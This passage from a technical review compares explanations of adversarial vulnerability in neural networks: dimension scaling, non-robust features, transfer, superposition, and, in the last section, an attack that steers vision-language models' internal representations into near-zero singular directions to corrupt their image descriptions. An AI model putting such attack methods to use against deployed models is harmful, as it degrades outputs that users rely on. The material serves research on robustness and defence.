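Under the linear argument, an attack's effect grows in proportion to the number of inputs, $d$, if the weights keep their size. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018) corrected this scaling in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*. Networks usually start training with random weights whose typical size is proportional to $1/\sqrt d$, which keeps signals from growing or fading from layer to layer. With these smaller weights, the attack's effect grows in proportion to $\sqrt d$. Enlarging the image from 32 to 64 pixels a side quadruples the inputs to 12,288 and halves the weights in the example to 0.005. The attack then moves the logit by 1.93 instead of 0.96, while the effect of noise stays at 0.017.

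Simon-Gabriel and colleagues extended the argument to deep networks. To first order, an attack with an $\ell_\infty$ limit of $\varepsilon$ raises the loss by $\varepsilon\lVert\nabla\ell\rVert_1$, where the $\ell_1$ norm is the sum of the absolute slopes. For ReLU networks with the standard random weights, they proved that

$$\lVert\nabla\ell\rVert_1 \propto \sqrt d,$$

almost regardless of the architecture. The theorem applies before training, and it doesn't cover residual networks such as ResNets.

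They tested the prediction on trained networks by copying the pixels of CIFAR-10 images to make versions 32, 64, 128 and 256 pixels a side. The copies add no information, and the networks all had the same number of parameters. Accuracy on clean images did not depend on image size, but the average gradient norm grew linearly with $\sqrt d$, and vulnerability rose with it. Adversarial training weakened this dependence on size and, when strong enough, removed it.

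Larger images do not have to make a classifier more vulnerable. A network could average each block of copied pixels and behave exactly as it would on the small image. In the linear example, this means weights of 0.0025 instead of 0.005, which brings the effect of the attack back to 0.96. The added vulnerability therefore comes from how networks are initialized, and ordinary training does not remove it. A second experiment, on 256-by-256-pixel photographs in 12 classes, supports this reading. Adversarial training on the full-sized images gave a better trade-off between accuracy and vulnerability than shrinking the images first.

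Simon-Gabriel and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks with several gradient penalties and forms of adversarial training, and found that the average gradient norm almost completely determined vulnerability, whichever method they used. They conclude that vulnerability is largely a first-order effect. But they limited their attacks to 0.5% of the pixel range in this comparison and 0.08% in the tests of image size, while the usual limit of 8/255 is 3.1%. Curvature affects the loss less, relative to the gradient, when perturbations are this small, so it could matter more at the usual limits.

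The theory shares the problem of scale, as Simon-Gabriel and colleagues acknowledge. They also found that gradients were larger on test images than on training images, and that the gap widened during training and with image size. They suggest that networks may return to something like their initial gradients away from the training data. *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?* (2023) varies the number of dimensions the attacker may use instead of the size of the image. In the linear example with 3,072 inputs, an attacker who controls a quarter of them can move the logit by 0.24, compared with 0.96 for an attacker who controls them all.

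### Predictive features that small changes can reverse

The gradient may be large because a small signal in the image really does predict its class. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, define a feature as any function $f$ that turns an image into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. With labels $y$ of 1 and −1, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label, and robustly useful if some correlation remains after the worst permitted change:

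$$\mathbb{E}[y\,f(x)]\ge\rho>0, \qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\delta}\,y\,f(x+\delta)\Big]\ge\gamma>0.$$

A non-robust feature here is one that meets the first condition but not the second. Ordinary training rewards a network for using any useful feature, so it does not favor robust ones.

Two independent, normally distributed measurements make this concrete. The first has class means of 1 and −1 and a standard deviation of 1. The second has class means of 0.02 and −0.02 and a standard deviation of 0.01. The second is the better guide to the class, although its two means are very close together. The most accurate classifier multiplies the first measurement by 2 and the second by 400, and adds the results:

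| Classifier | Accuracy, no attack | Accuracy, $\ell_2$ limit of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Both measurements | 98.7% | 1.3% |
| First measurement only | 84.1% | 82.9% |

The boundary is straight in both cases. The steep slope of 400 follows from the statistics of the data, not from a flaw in training, since no classifier could be more accurate on unaltered data. Robustness here lowers clean accuracy by more than 14 points.

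#### Training on images with the wrong labels

Ilyas and colleagues changed the training data to test whether real image collections contain such features. For each image, they chose a target class, added a small perturbation that made an ordinary network predict that class, and labelled the image with it. A picture of a dog might look unchanged but carry the label "cat", so the whole training set looks mislabelled to a person.

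A new network trained on this set still classified the unaltered test images with good accuracy. In one version, the target label was random, so the visible content was unrelated to it. In the other, every image of a given class received the same wrong label. If dogs were labeled as cats, for example, a network that learned what dogs look like would misclassify the dogs in the test set, so learning from visible content should have lowered accuracy. The perturbations must therefore contain patterns that also occur in ordinary images of the target class.

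In a second experiment, Ilyas and colleagues took an adversarially trained network and, for each training image, adjusted an unrelated image until it produced nearly the same activations as the training image in the network's penultimate layer. The new images kept mainly the features that the robust network used. A network trained normally on these images had substantial robust accuracy on the original test set. When the activations came from an ordinary network instead, the newly trained network had good clean accuracy but almost no robustness. Both findings held when the newly trained network had a different architecture from the one that supplied the activations.

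According to *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), several research groups examined these results in a published discussion, and even those that were initially sceptical could not refute them, and instead largely replicated and extended them. But the results don't cover every adversarial example. Ilyas and colleagues cite adversarial examples that Nakkiran constructed, from which a new network learns nothing useful. They claim that useful non-robust features are enough to cause vulnerability, not that they are the only cause.

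This account is compatible with the geometric ones. A network that relies on a feature which a tiny change can reverse must respond steeply to that change, and the input Fisher matrix will usually have a large eigenvalue as a result. The feature account explains why the direction became steep. Jetley and colleagues had reached a similar view through geometry when they found that their networks used the most curved directions to tell classes apart. The feature account does contradict the idea that sensitive directions are accidents of training, which a smoothness penalty could remove without any loss of accuracy.

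### Why local geometry does not explain transfer

Examples that fool one network often fool another, and no measurement on a single network can explain this. Let one linear classifier have weights $w$ and another have weights $v$, with an angle $\theta$ between them. The best attack of $\ell_2$ length $\varepsilon$ on the first moves the logit of the second by

$$\varepsilon\,\lVert v\rVert\cos\theta.$$

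If $w$ and $v$ were random directions in the 3,072-dimensional input space, their cosine would typically be about 0.018 in size, and the attack would transfer no better than noise. It transfers well only if training has aligned $w$ and $v$. The gradient norms, Fisher eigenvalues and curvatures of the two networks contain no information about $\theta$, the angle between $w$ and $v$.

Goodfellow and colleagues gave the first account of transfer with their linear explanation. Ilyas and colleagues made it more specific by arguing that networks trained on similar data learn similar non-robust features, so a perturbation that reverses one of these features affects all the networks. The curvature theory faces the same difficulty across images, because it attributes universal perturbations to curved directions that images share but doesn't explain why they share them. The difficulty also appeared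 when Zhao and colleagues tested transfer on MNIST. Eigenvector attacks made on adversarially trained networks fooled ordinary ones 80.52% of the time, while attacks made on ordinary networks fooled adversarially trained ones 22.51% of the time. Zhao and colleagues did not explain the asymmetry.

### Superposition

Another possible explanation is superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has dimensions, so some feature directions must overlap. Elhage and colleagues, who developed the idea in 2022, suggested that attackers exploit these overlaps.

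Suppose a network has to find the largest of four numbers, $x_1$ to $x_4$, but its middle layer has only two dimensions. It can store $x_1$ and $x_3$ in opposite directions along one axis and $x_2$ and $x_4$ along the other. The four logits are then

$$z_1=x_1-x_3,\quad z_2=x_2-x_4,\quad z_3=x_3-x_1,\quad z_4=x_4-x_2.$$

For the input (0.5, 0.4, 0, 0), the first logit is 0.5 and the second is 0.4, so the network correctly predicts class 1. Raising $x_3$ to 0.2 lowers the first logit to 0.3, and the network now predicts class 2, although $x_1$ is still the largest number. With four dimensions, the network could store each number separately, and this error would be impossible. The network is linear, so curvature plays no part here either.

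*Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) studies trained networks on a task of this kind, with accuracy above 95%. When the middle layer had as many dimensions as there were classes, 1,000 attempts at each attack size tested produced no adversarial examples. When the layer's width was fixed, robust accuracy fell steadily as the number of classes grew. Attacks also closely matched the direction predicted from the overlaps between features, with cosine similarities of 0.92 to 0.97. This match is less informative, because a gradient attack on a linear network should find the optimal direction whether or not features overlap.

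Their results on transfer are more valuable. When the inputs were independent, networks with different random starts arranged their features differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred. Pairing the inputs raised this to 33%. When correlations linked all the inputs in a ring, the networks learned nearly identical arrangements and 98% of attacks transferred. The data determined how the networks arranged their features, and attacks transferred because the networks shared an arrangement.

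#### Evidence from image classifiers

Stevinson and colleagues then trained vision transformers with a narrow layer before the logits. For each successful attack, they compared how the logits of the uninvolved classes changed with how much those classes' weight vectors overlapped with the attack direction. On CIFAR-10, the correlation was 0.89 when the layer had two dimensions and 0.16 when it had ten. Without a narrow layer, stronger weight decay raised the correlation from 0.14 to 0.79 as the features occupied fewer dimensions.

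Part of this correlation follows from the chain rule. To first order, the change in each logit is the product of its weight vector and the change in the last layer's activations. In two dimensions, changes that move the input from one class to another can vary little in direction, so the two profiles will tend to agree even if the overlap doesn't help the attacker. A better test is whether robustness returns when the overlap shrinks. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, report that the transformers' adversarial robustness stayed low and roughly flat as the layer widened, although the mean overlap on CIFAR-10 fell from 0.61 to 0.12. Overlap between classes in the final layer therefore can't be the main cause of these transformers' vulnerability, though overlap in earlier layers might be.

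Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, argue that superposition may be the primary cause of adversarial vulnerability. They trained small networks to compress 100 features into 20 dimensions and reconstruct them. When the features were rarer, the networks stored more of them, and vulnerability, measured by reconstruction error, rose with the number of features per dimension. The correlation was 0.99 for one type of attack. Adversarial training lowered the number of features per dimension, so superposition and robustness each affected the other in these models.

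They could not change superposition directly in ResNet-18 networks trained on ImageNet, so they used sparse autoencoders, which approximate a network's activations as sums of a few directions from a large learned list. The approximation was better for more robust networks. They take this as a sign of less superposition and could think of no other explanation. But adversarial training may make a network discard non-robust features, which would make its activations easier to reconstruct even if the remaining features overlapped as much as before.

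Bereska and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, estimated an effective number of features from how evenly activity spreads across an autoencoder's directions. If superposition were the main cause of vulnerability, adversarial training should always lower this number, but it did so only in some settings. On MNIST and a similar set of clothing images, the number fell by up to 60% with ten classes but rose by up to 100% with two. It fell in narrow networks and rose in wide ones. In a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the early layers lost features while the deeper ones gained many. Stevinson and colleagues claim only that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability, and Shi and colleagues reasonably consider its necessity and its prevalence in ordinary deep networks unresolved.

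Superposition and non-robust features are competing explanations of where slopes come from. In the four-number example, raising $x_3$ adds evidence for class 2 only in the network's compressed representation, not in the data. If most adversarial perturbations worked this way, a new network that stored its features differently should learn little from them. The relabelling experiment shows, however, that perturbations for real images carry information about the target class. Gorton and Lewis reply that attacks activate interfering combinations of useful features, which would also let a new network learn from the perturbations. Telling the two explanations apart would require changing how much the features overlap in a real network without changing which features it uses.

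### Directions that a layer almost erases

In *On Adversarial Vulnerability of Vision-Language Models*, Krishnamurthy Ramanaik, Callies and colleagues (2026) study individual layers of models that answer questions about images. A weight matrix scales its input along a set of perpendicular directions, each by its own factor, called a singular value. Most earlier work on weight matrices attributed adversarial vulnerability to the largest singular values, which amplify small changes. Krishnamurthy Ramanaik and colleagues instead attribute it to the directions with singular values close to zero, along which the layer erases nearly everything.

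Shifting a representation into directions with singular values near 0 does harm by taking length away from directions that the layer passes on, even though a small change along a near-zero direction hardly affects the layer's output by itself. If half of the representation's squared length moves from directions with a singular value of 1 into near-zero directions, the output shrinks by about 30%, and the information carried by the part that moved is lost.

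Krishnamurthy Ramanaik and colleagues first ran an existing attack that makes a model's internal representations differ from those of the clean image, without regard to singular values. The representations moved towards the ten bottom directions in two types of projection inside the models' feed-forward blocks, but not in the attention layers. With changes limited to 0.002 to 0.005 per pixel, a new attack that rewards this movement damaged the models' image descriptions more than six existing attacks did. Steering towards the top directions caused only minor damage.

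The new attack's advantage varied widely between models. On a measure of how well the description kept its meaning, it lowered the score of Qwen2.5-VL by 8% to 20% more than the strongest existing attack did, LLaVA-1.5 by up to 7% more, and Gemma 3 by less than 1% more. The study attributes this to Qwen2.5-VL having the most near-zero directions. But when the study counts layers whose smallest singular value is near zero, LLaVA-1.5 has the largest share at every threshold where the counts are nonzero. At a threshold of 0.001, for example, such layers make up 27.67% of the total in LLaVA-1.5, 24.90% in Qwen2.5-VL and 12.22% in Gemma 3. The counts do separate Gemma 3 from the other two, but three models and 100 images are weak evidence for a general rule.

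This mechanism needs no curvature, but it still depends on sensitivity to the input. A change of at most 0.005 per pixel can push a later layer's representation into that layer's bottom directions only if the earlier layers amplify it. The end-to-end Jacobian combines this amplification with the later layer's effect, so an explanation based on the Jacobian could be compatible with this one. The bottom directions would then help to explain how an attack destroys a description once it has moved the representation, but the steepness of the earlier layers would still be needed to explain why so small a change can move it that far.
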